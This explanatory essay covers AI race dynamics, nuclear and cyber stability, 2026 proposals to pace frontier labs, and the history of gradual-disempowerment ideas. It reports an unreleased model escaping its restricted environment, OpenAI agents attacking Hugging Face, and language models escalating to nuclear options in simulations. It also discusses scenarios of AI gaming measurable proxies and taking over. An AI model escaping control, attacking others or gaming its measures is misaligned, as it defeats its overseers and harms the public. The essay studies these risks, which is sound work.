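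The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams have the same safety level, *s*, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *se*, so it gains *se*ε/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*.

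The equilibrium changes if teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if its capability is low and takes full precautions if it is high enough. If all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, for example, it sets safety at 0.1 and accepts a 90 percent risk of disaster.

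The formulas give these risks when μ is 2, so that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

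More enmity never makes the race safer, and the race is always at least as safe when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, as when they know some. The other patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. When μ and enmity are both low, making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

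The model also shows that one team can do little alone to reduce the risk. With five ignorant teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one team switched to complete safety and the others did not react, it would win only about 3 percent of the time, and the overall risk would fall from 60 to 58 percent.

These percentages are not forecasts. The highest ones assume that teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, but few people would think so if the disaster might kill them. With five teams and a lower enmity of 0.1, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 12 percent if every team knows all of them. The model also has only one race, one winner and one decision about safety, whereas real labs release many systems and can learn from each other's accidents.

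Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring research approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. Merging has a drawback that their model leaves out, which is that a team with no competitors would have a great deal of power.

### How better tracking could threaten nuclear deterrence

A second strike is a state's retaliation after a nuclear attack. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how it became central to the Cold War. While the United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons, it tried to preserve that lead by building more of them. As the Soviet Union caught up, planners began to consider the advantage of striking first, which led states to rely on an assured ability to retaliate. From the early 1960s, deterrence rested on the idea that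 neither side could win a nuclear war.

A second-strike force is secure if enough of it would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. States protect such forces by hiding submarines at sea, moving missiles on land and hardening the communications that carry the order to fire. AI could weaken these protections by combining data from satellites, underwater microphones and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, command systems, as well as weapons, could become vulnerable, and a surviving submarine is of little use if nobody can send it orders.

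Better tracking of enemy weapons might lead a defensive state to strike first even though it would much prefer peace. Suppose the state loses nothing in peace and 100 units if it is struck first. If its enemy's forces are secure, it loses 90 by striking first, because most of the enemy's weapons survive and the enemy fires them back. Striking first then makes sense only if the state is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If better tracking lets it destroy most of those weapons, it loses only 40 by striking first, and it has reason to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 40 percent likely.

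Its enemy can make the same calculation. Each state knows the other now needs less provocation to attack, so both think an attack is more likely. A false alarm they would once have ignored could then start a war.

The pressure can arise even if no country can find every submarine. A government that fears for its forces might disperse its missiles or allow lower-ranking officers to launch them. Its rival could mistake those precautions for preparations to attack.

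There are good reasons to think that second-strike forces will stay secure. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of them at almost the same time, because one surviving submarine could devastate many cities. Software can only analyse what sensors detect, and seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so a quiet submarine leaves little to analyse. The defender can also use AI, for instance to design decoys or find out which signals give its submarines away. Since nobody can rehearse such an attack in full, a leader would have to stake the country's survival on an untested system.

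These arguments count heavily against a government calmly deciding to disarm its rival. They are less reassuring in a crisis, when a government may assume the worst about what its enemy can see. They also apply less to states with few submarines or with missiles at fixed sites. Experience offers limited help because deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens", as two historians of nuclear strategy quoted by Fujimoto and Benz put it.

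AI could also make a crisis worse through the advice it gives. Fujimoto and Benz summarize a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Those models are now well behind the best ones, and a simulation is a poor guide to what officers would do with such advice. Bad advice from a model would also be closer to an accident than to a structural harm, although an army might rely on that advice because it feared a faster enemy.

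### The same logic in cyber operations

In the "cybersecurity dilemma", a state that wants only to defend itself has reason to break into other states' networks. Access to a rival's systems can give early warning of an attack, and a state cannot count on getting in after a crisis has begun. But a rival that discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell whether its purpose is to gather intelligence or to prepare sabotage, since both begin with the same break-in.

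Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that many analysts expect AI to strengthen cyber attack more than defence. If it does, states would feel more pressure to break into rivals' systems early and to escalate quickly in a crisis, before losing their access or their own systems. But AI can also find and repair weaknesses in a defender's software, and the pressure would ease if it helped defenders more than attackers.

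Cyber operations could connect the military problem to the race between labs. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states respond to a rival's bid for dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. If it worked as intended, the threat of sabotage would discourage racing. But a state would have to judge whether a rival's project was a bid for dominance, and the need to act before the project succeeded would give it another reason to strike early on uncertain evidence.

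### Attempts to slow the race in 2026

During 2026, leading AI companies began to say publicly that they were moving too fast. OpenAI first slowed down alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company also paused such training in September, then held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

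In the two-lab example, neither lab would pause. OpenAI may have judged the danger greater than the example assumes, or worried about its reputation after its own agents misbehaved. The pauses show that competition does not fully determine what a lab does. They are weaker evidence that one lab's restraint makes everyone safer, since rivals could continue.

OpenAI's leaders wanted company. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that chief executive Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs. Days later Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, published a plan for doing something similar. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted to slow the improvement of AI without stopping it, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm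 of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. The plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

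On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that shared rules are needed to keep cautious labs from falling behind. They said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

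A shared limit requires a common measure, and Altman and Brockman favoured perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) also published OpenAI's scores, while acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

Perplexity measures a model after its initial training on text, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years separate them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have done little to slow that progress.

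Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool, but warned that a limit based on it would have drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would have to mitigate. A limit on perplexity alone might lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, since rivals who limit one kind of competition may compete harder in another.

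In the racing model, knowing that a rival is close can lead a team to cut back on safety, so labs that exchange scores or otherwise publish their progress might make the race worse. Yet labs can hardly agree on limits while hiding what they have built, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Transparency seems most likely to help if an agreement soon follows.

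By early December the labs had a candidate measure but no agreement. Constantin notes that the OpenAI proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Amodei's evaluators could do some of the checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation for enforcement, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

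In the two-lab example, a penalty of 5 for being fast would keep a lab careful if its rival was careful too. If the rival was fast, the penalty would have to exceed 28. Rewards for caution would have the same effect. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a lab's good practices attract recruits and lead other companies to copy them. Such rewards might keep careful labs careful, but they would have to be much larger to slow down labs that are already racing.

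Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A leading company can benefit from a rule that keeps its competitors from catching up. This conflict of interest is a reason to have someone outside the industry set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

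Agreement between states would be harder. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could measure the neutrons coming from a missile's warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system is dangerous. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology may change before diplomats finish negotiating. Even nuclear arms control is in difficulty, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

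### Rivals without a binding agreement

Both mechanisms require rivals who cannot bind one another to an agreement. A lab with no competitor would expect a payoff of 100 from being careful and 60 from being fast, so it would have no reason to hurry. Two labs with an enforceable contract could both be careful and expect 50 each. Similarly, a state facing no other nuclear power would have no attack to pre-empt, and two states that could make a first strike impossible would have no reason to fear each other's preparations.

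Removing rivals is not always desirable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman defend competition between companies partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. A binding agreement would preserve that benefit, which is one reason to prefer an agreement to a merger.

An analyst can use these conditions to check whether another AI risk works the same way, by imagining a single company or government in place of the rivals, or an unbreakable agreement between them, and asking whether the danger remains. For example, companies replace people with AI partly because of competition, but a monopoly might also replace people if AI were cheaper.

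## Accounts of slow loss of control before 2025

Between 2019 and 2024, several researchers described how people could lose control to AI slowly, without a sudden takeover. Some of their accounts depend on competition, such as the race between labs, and others on the limits of what people can measure or understand. The structural perspective may have developed into the idea of gradual disempowerment through this work, or the work may be a separate line of thought that reached a similar conclusion.

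### Optimizing what can be measured

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, rejected the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posted his alternative on 17 March 2019, five weeks after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. It has two parts, and the first is the one that resembles gradual disempowerment. (In the second, training produces AI systems that seek influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.)

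Part one argues that AI helps people reach goals they can measure more than it helps them reach other goals, because machine learning needs a measure of success. A system either tries many things and does more of what succeeds, or predicts which action will succeed and takes it. A hospital, for example, might find it easy to train a system that raises patients' satisfaction scores and hard to train one that makes patients healthier. At first, the same changes might improve both scores and health. But a more capable system could find ways to raise the scores without improving health, and managers who saw only the scores would have no reason to intervene.

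Christiano feared that this could happen throughout society and cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In a comment below the post, he imagined systems that do whatever they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. Such systems might well avoid killing anyone. Even after things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for humans.

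Several readers doubted that this would last. Tobias Baumann pointed out that organizations already chase what is easy to measure, and asked why AI should make the habit worse. Christiano answered that current methods are especially good at measurable goals, though he agreed that this need not always be true of AI. Rohin Shah expected people to solve the problem by default, because AI could also improve human reasoning. Carl Shulman thought the situation was unstable, because people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse the damage. He expected people who could no longer reverse it to lose almost everything soon.

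Christiano partly agreed with Shulman. He expected AI systems to take over by force soon after part one, perhaps within about a year, so the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker. He focused on the slow phase because he thought it contained people's last chances to change the outcome.

He was also describing what would happen if people failed to solve "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. If engineers learned to train AI on goals that nobody can easily measure, most of the danger in part one would disappear. In the 2025 paper, by contrast, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

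### Harm without a responsible developer

Andrew Critch, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger came closer to that position in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They observed that most technical research on catastrophic risk concerned one person or one united institution instructing one AI system.

Critch and Krueger expected the arrangement of one system obeying one person to break down soon after it began to work. Outsiders would want a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and rivals to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. It implies that a method for making one system obey one person could lead to many obedient systems whose combined effects nobody had planned. They cite the "flash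 crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing investors' trading algorithms interacted and share prices collapsed.

They call the larger danger "prepotent" AI. Its effects on the Earth would be at least as great as humanity's have been so far, and people could not stop them even if everyone agreed to try. A whole economy could be prepotent even if no single machine in it was.

In one route to such an economy, people set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient. These corporations outcompete human-run ones and spread into mining, oil and forestry, until they can supply one another with everything they need. Humanity then loses its "trade leverage", because the corporations no longer need anything that people could threaten to withhold. Nobody has made the economy as a whole safe, because nobody was responsible for building it. Its waste or its use of resources could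 make the planet uninhabitable for humans, who can survive only within a narrow range of conditions.

Critch and Krueger also consider "enfeeblement", in which people become physically or mentally weaker because machines do their work. A weakened society might mismanage dangerous technologies it inherited from more capable generations.

The loss of trade leverage closely resembles the mechanism in the 2025 paper, since in both cases people have influence partly because others need them. But Critch and Krueger limited their subject to human extinction, so their agenda excludes a case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which people live comfortably but have no influence. Critch and Krueger also did not argue that any of their scenarios was likely.

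### Processes that continue when participants change

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tried to explain why intervening against particular companies or AI systems might not stop an automated economy that was becoming dangerous. A process is robust if it continues when somebody interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic if it does not much matter which participant performs which role.

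Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, explained it in terms of markets. To understand a failure involving many companies, he recommended looking at whether the market has monopolies, unions or effective regulation, rather than at what particular firms do.

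This resembles the one-actor test, but Critch also explained why the risk survives when one actor changes. He thought a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course as a thermostat corrects the temperature. For example, a company that refuses to automate loses customers to companies that have automated, so machines end up doing the work anyway.

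Some risks pass the one-actor test without having any such loop. If a thousand hikers each drop a little litter on a mountain, it makes almost no difference when one of them stops. But if half of them stop, the litter falls by half, because nobody drops more to make up for it. By contrast, if half the companies in a market refuse to automate, the other half may take their customers. Persuading individuals therefore reduces litter but may do very little to limit automation.

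Critch did not think all robust processes were harmful. He supported a proposal for competing private regulators, partly because competition could help oversight keep up with the technology. He also thought people could both give individual AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity and reduce the competitive pressure on everyone who uses them.

### The production web

Critch told several versions of his main illustration, a story he called the production web. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another their engineers. In a faster version, automated organizations that trade in a new digital currency transform the world economy within about a year. In every version, people lose control and eventually die out.

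Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, retold the story. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety. They placed the story under "diffusion of responsibility", their category for harms from technology that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating. It goes as follows:

1. Competing companies sell "management assistants", software that studies a firm's finances and communications and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work. One company adds a version that can do engineering, including improving the assistant itself.
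2. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job more quickly and cheaply than people. Most workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Goods become cheaper, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country.
3. Some companies insist on keeping human workers but cannot match their rivals' prices. Almost every company either closes or automates completely.
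4. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, because they can make deals faster that way. Together they can now operate without any other company's help.
5. Auditors cannot follow what the companies are doing. Even board members no longer know whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
6. The companies stop needing to appease anyone, and less and less of their activity benefits people. By the time everyone recognizes the danger, people depend on the companies for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out.

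The 2023 version leaves the ending open. At best, people organize a shutdown and endure decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. Otherwise they fight the automated companies or die out before they can organize a defence.

Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. They also point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. The second example makes it plausible that an industry could resist control. But oil companies still need human workers and customers, so it does not show what an industry would do if it needed neither.

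The weakest part of the story is the change from helpful companies to harmful ones. Competition explains why companies automate, but a fully automated company could still serve its owners. If its AI pursued the shareholders' goals, the company could be about as efficient as its rivals and use the proceeds for the shareholders' benefit. People without shares might still depend on taxes or charity, but that would be inequality among people rather than humanity losing control.

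In Critch and Russell's story, loss of control depends on a technical failure, misalignment in individual AI systems, as well as on competition between companies. The systems learn by imitating business leaders and acquire an opaque mixture of goals that includes profit, size, market share and social status.

Competition alone could also cause the damage if serving people were expensive. Suppose a factory must spend 10 percent more to avoid poisoning a river. An owner who pays will lose customers to one who doesn't, even if the AI in both factories is perfectly obedient. Governments could require every factory to pay, but in one of Critch's 2021 versions, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries must relax their rules or fall behind.

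Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The figure is his personal judgement, and the outcome depends on several steps that people could still interrupt.

### Competition as a long-run constraint

The idea that competition can override what people want is older than these scenarios. Allan Dafoe examined it in *On technological determinism* (2015), four years before he and Zwetsloot proposed the structural perspective. Technological determinism is the view that technology largely determines how societies develop. Critics reply that people choose which technologies to adopt and how to use them.

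As Kulveit and colleagues summarize the article, Dafoe argued that people can be free for a time to make choices that leave them less competitive, while economic and military competition limits what can survive in the long run. A kingdom might refuse to adopt firearms for generations, for instance, but if its neighbours adopt them, it may eventually have to do the same or risk conquest. Someone comparing kingdoms over several centuries might therefore see almost none of the free choice visible in one kingdom over a decade.

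*Anarchy as architect* (2024), by MacInnes and co-authors, applies similar reasoning to how states treat their own people. "Anarchy" here means that no authority above states protects them from one another. MacInnes and co-authors argue that competition between states strongly influences how far each supports human flourishing: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." They also argue that a technology that seems beneficial can leave people worse off by making unequal societies more competitive.

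A new crop could have this effect. Suppose it feeds twice as many people but also lets rulers store the harvest, tax it and support a large army. Farmers might be better off growing the crop without such rulers, but neighbouring armies could conquer them. The crop would then spread together with a form of government that most people disliked.

This theory gives the production web a more general basis because it does not depend on any particular kind of AI. It also suggests why a state might treat its people worse if treating them well stopped being useful. But the theory describes a tendency, which requires competition severe enough to eliminate states that behave differently. A rich country with strong allies can keep many inefficient policies for a long time. Rivals can also change which policies are effective, for example by jointly punishing any state that mistreats its people.

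### Accumulated harms and a final trigger

In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a catastrophe comes abruptly, with "accumulative" ones. On the accumulative hypothesis, which does not centre on competition, AI causes many smaller harms that gradually weaken a society's economic and political structures, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

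For example, AI-generated fraud might make people distrust their banks, propaganda might make them distrust elections, and automated systems might leave the power grid easier to attack. A country might survive any one of these problems. But if all of them had been getting worse for years, a cyberattack that would once have caused a week of disruption could bring down the government, because people no longer believed official instructions and had no savings they could reach.

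This resembles the avalanche in the 2019 article, since removing one trigger would leave the society vulnerable to the next. But the accumulated harms can include misuse and accidents as well as the effects of incentives. If fraud was causing much of the damage, stopping it might therefore reduce the risk substantially without changing any incentives.

The hypothesis also differs from gradual disempowerment in how the catastrophe happens. Kasirzadeh describes a society that becomes fragile and then collapses, whereas in the 2025 account institutions may keep working very well while people lose influence over them, and no final shock is necessary. A measure of resilience, such as how quickly a country recovers from a blackout, could therefore reveal growing fragility but miss this loss of influence.

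### Does the later idea descend from the earlier one?

The 2025 paper cites Christiano's post, Critch and Krueger's agenda, *TASRA*, and the works by Kasirzadeh, Dafoe and MacInnes, but not Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. Kulveit and colleagues write that one of the risks in *TASRA* "matches ours", and quote its summary of the production web. They say their argument generalizes earlier studies of how AI might affect particular societal systems.

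These choices suggest that the six did not set out to develop the structural perspective, since people who extend an idea usually name it. They may still have known of it despite the missing citation. Krueger, one of the six, recommended the *Clarifications* post in 2023, and that post draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work. The reference list also omits Critch's 2021 post, even though *TASRA* retells the story from it. An omission from the list is therefore weak evidence that a work had no influence.

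The 2019 article could also have reached them indirectly. Critch and Russell open their discussion of diffusion of responsibility by citing it for the point that automated processes can cause harm even when nobody in particular is responsible. Critch had already discussed the article in 2021, when he called structural risk a "fairly agent-agnostic perspective" but thought that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to the control loops that keep harmful processes going.

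Critch therefore knew the article and saw the resemblance, but this does not show that he took his idea from it. He also credited the blogger Scott Alexander's 2016 description of an "ascended economy", in which companies operate without people and gradually come to disregard human values. Critch and Krueger trace the warning about a self-sufficient machine economy to a 1951 lecture by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Kulveit and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's 2002 warning that evolutionary development might slowly erode humanity's potential or even its core values. The fear of a slow loss of control is therefore older than the structural perspective.

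In January 2022, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed part one of Christiano's scenario among AI risks with structural causes. A footnote adds that the avalanche comparison is "essentially the same idea" as Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes. So three years before the 2025 paper, people who worked with the structural perspective already thought that it covered slow loss of control to AI.

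This shows that the ideas are similar but doesn't establish that one came from the other. Clarke and Whittlestone were classifying other people's scenarios, and Christiano had presented his as a failure of alignment. The footnote also leaves out the control loop, the part Critch found missing from the 2019 article.

The 2025 paper's authorship is more direct evidence that it grew out of Christiano's and Critch's work. Krueger co-wrote the 2020 agenda, and Kulveit had been discussing these scenarios since 2019. In a comment on Christiano's post, Kulveit gave reasons for "careful optimism". One was that human values may be built partly from goals that are easy to measure, in which case the measures that AI optimizes might capture what people care about. He added that he did not know whether this was true.

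Dafoe connects the two lines of work. He wrote the 2015 article that Kulveit and colleagues cite and co-wrote the 2019 article that they do not. Both the structural perspective and gradual disempowerment use his earlier point that competition can lead to results that people would not choose. The two ideas therefore seem to share a source rather than one deriving from the other, although some influence may have passed from one to the other through Critch and Krueger. This history does not settle how to classify them, because researchers can arrive independently at a special case of an older idea.

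## Gradual disempowerment: institutions serve people because they need them

Most pre-2025 accounts of slow loss of control explain why people would hand work over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues first explain that companies and governments have a reason to serve people because they need people's work.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as for AI systems. A societal system is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They do not mean that today's economies and governments are just, or that they satisfy everyone. Their argument consists of six claims:

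1. Societal systems such as economies and governments are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of alignment will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
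4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in others.
6. If the systems become increasingly misaligned, especially together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. They might even become unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

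The first four claims apply within a single system, such as the economy or the state, while the last two concern how the loss might spread between systems, including culture.

A strike is explicit alignment, because workers deliberately withhold their labour to change what a company does. Even when nobody is striking, a company has reason to treat its workers tolerably because it needs them to turn up and do the job well, and this is implicit alignment. The distinction is blurry. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice as explicit, but later treat everyday purchases as mostly implicit and give boycotts, donations and avoiding certain employers as examples of explicit steering.

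Explicit alignment often depends on implicit alignment. A strike costs an employer little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters have no money to spend. This is why both kinds of alignment would weaken under the third claim.

### How the economy comes to need people less

Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, and the share of GDP that pays for labour at around 60 percent. In their example, farmers, scientists, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee mostly out of self-interest, and customers can afford it mainly because they too do paid work.

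If AI did most of this work, most income would no longer go to workers. Unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale, households would lose much of their influence over what companies make.

Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks and left other tasks to people. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to decide what to calculate, whereas AI might eventually do both.

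Wages may give little warning of the change. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Wages can rise at first because the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks. If AI drafts building plans in seconds but an engineer must still approve each one, builders will pay engineers very well until AI can approve plans too.

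Kulveit and colleagues expect four pressures to push companies toward AI. The most familiar is competition, which could lead companies to let AI choose their investments and suppliers as well as do their work.

AI is also easier to scale than human skill. A hospital that needs another radiologist has to find someone with years of training, but it can run another copy of a program for the cost of the computing power. Investors therefore have reason to favour companies that rely on software over companies that have to recruit.

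Employment rules add to the cost of human work. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and costs the employer another $10,000 in payroll taxes and insurance. If an AI system does the same job for $55,000, the employer saves $5,000 by switching, even though the system costs more than the worker's wage.

Finally, people may stop investing in human skills before AI can replace those skills. A student who expects software to take over bookkeeping within ten years has little reason to learn bookkeeping, and firms have little reason to teach it. Bookkeepers then become scarce, and firms need the software even more.

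Only competition requires a rival, so even a monopoly would feel the other three pressures.

The fourth claim is that markets could also become more harmful. A lender that profits from late fees, for instance, has reason to seek out borrowers who will keep missing payments. AI might find those borrowers more accurately than the lender's staff, and it might not refuse the work. An industry that harms people currently has to find employees who will tolerate the harm. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such industries could easily use competent AI workers instead.

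### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence over the economy while growing richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In an invented example, output grows from 100 to 1,000, after allowing for inflation, while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 10 percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% |
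| Labour income | 60 | 100 |
| All other income | 40 | 900 |

Workers' income rises by two-thirds, so if there are as many workers as before, they can live much better. But their share of all income falls from more than half to a tenth, so a company deciding what to produce has far less reason to favor them over other buyers.

Whether humanity has lost influence depends on who controls the other 900. If it goes to human shareholders, the economy still serves people, though very unequally. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems will increasingly control the money and make the decisions. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as vast computing facilities working toward goals that matter to no human. The fall in labour's share would remove one source of human influence, but people would be disempowered only if they lost the others too.

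In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. The invented economy could reach this point through competition for land. If the amount of land is fixed and everyone spends a fifth of their income on it, workers could at first afford 60 percent of the land but later only 10 percent, despite their higher income. If data centres and solar farms took most of the rest, food could become expensive while films and software became almost free.

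Kulveit and colleagues describe two other routes to absolute disempowerment. Companies might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive, because they could earn more by serving AI. Markets might also become too fast and complex for people to take part in or regulate. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

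This is a much stronger prediction than relative disempowerment. Better technology could increase the supply of food and energy faster than AI used them up, and a government could reserve farmland for people whatever the market price. Whether people could still meet their needs would then depend largely on the government.

### How the state comes to need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people for much the same reason companies do. They cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that states became more responsive partly because rulers depended on their populations for taxes, soldiers and administrators.

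A government funded by taxes on wages gains when its citizens are healthy and skilled. If a year of schooling costs $10,000 and adds $15,000 to the taxes that a pupil later pays, even a selfish ruler has reason to build schools. If AI will do that pupil's job, the extra revenue disappears and the ruler needs another reason to build them.

Soldiers and police officers restrain a government in two ways. They can refuse orders, such as an order to fire on protesters. They also have family and friends among the population, so if a government badly mistreats the people, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance could also help a government predict unrest and stop it early, which would make revolution a less credible last resort.

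Officials have a less visible influence because they decide how to apply the law to particular people. A government might replace them with AI to save money or keep up with rival states. It might also want more control, since an AI system that works as intended does not take bribes, build its own power base or resist on grounds of conscience. Replacing officials could therefore both reduce corruption and remove a check on bad government.

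Elections depend on this cooperation too. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers and officials to go along with it. If AI did their work, the president might need hardly anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens might enjoy low crime and excellent public services while losing the ability to influence or even understand their government. At the extreme, the state would treat people as threats or inconveniences to manage.

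A ruler who needs people's cooperation may try to control them instead of serving them. Kulveit and colleagues present mass education as a response to states' dependence on their citizens. But in a 2022 article they cite, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after violent revolts, in order to teach children to obey.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

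No state has yet replaced its taxpayers with AI, but some governments already rely largely on oil for revenue. Political scientists call these rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how a government can become less responsive to its citizens when it depends less on them. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly.

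The political scientist Michael Ross provided influential evidence for this theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences such as income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He also found tentative evidence that low taxes and generous government spending dampen demands for democracy.

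But comparisons between countries can mislead. A country with a powerful king and weak courts might have stayed authoritarian even without oil. Dictatorship could also cause dependence on oil by frightening off other industries.

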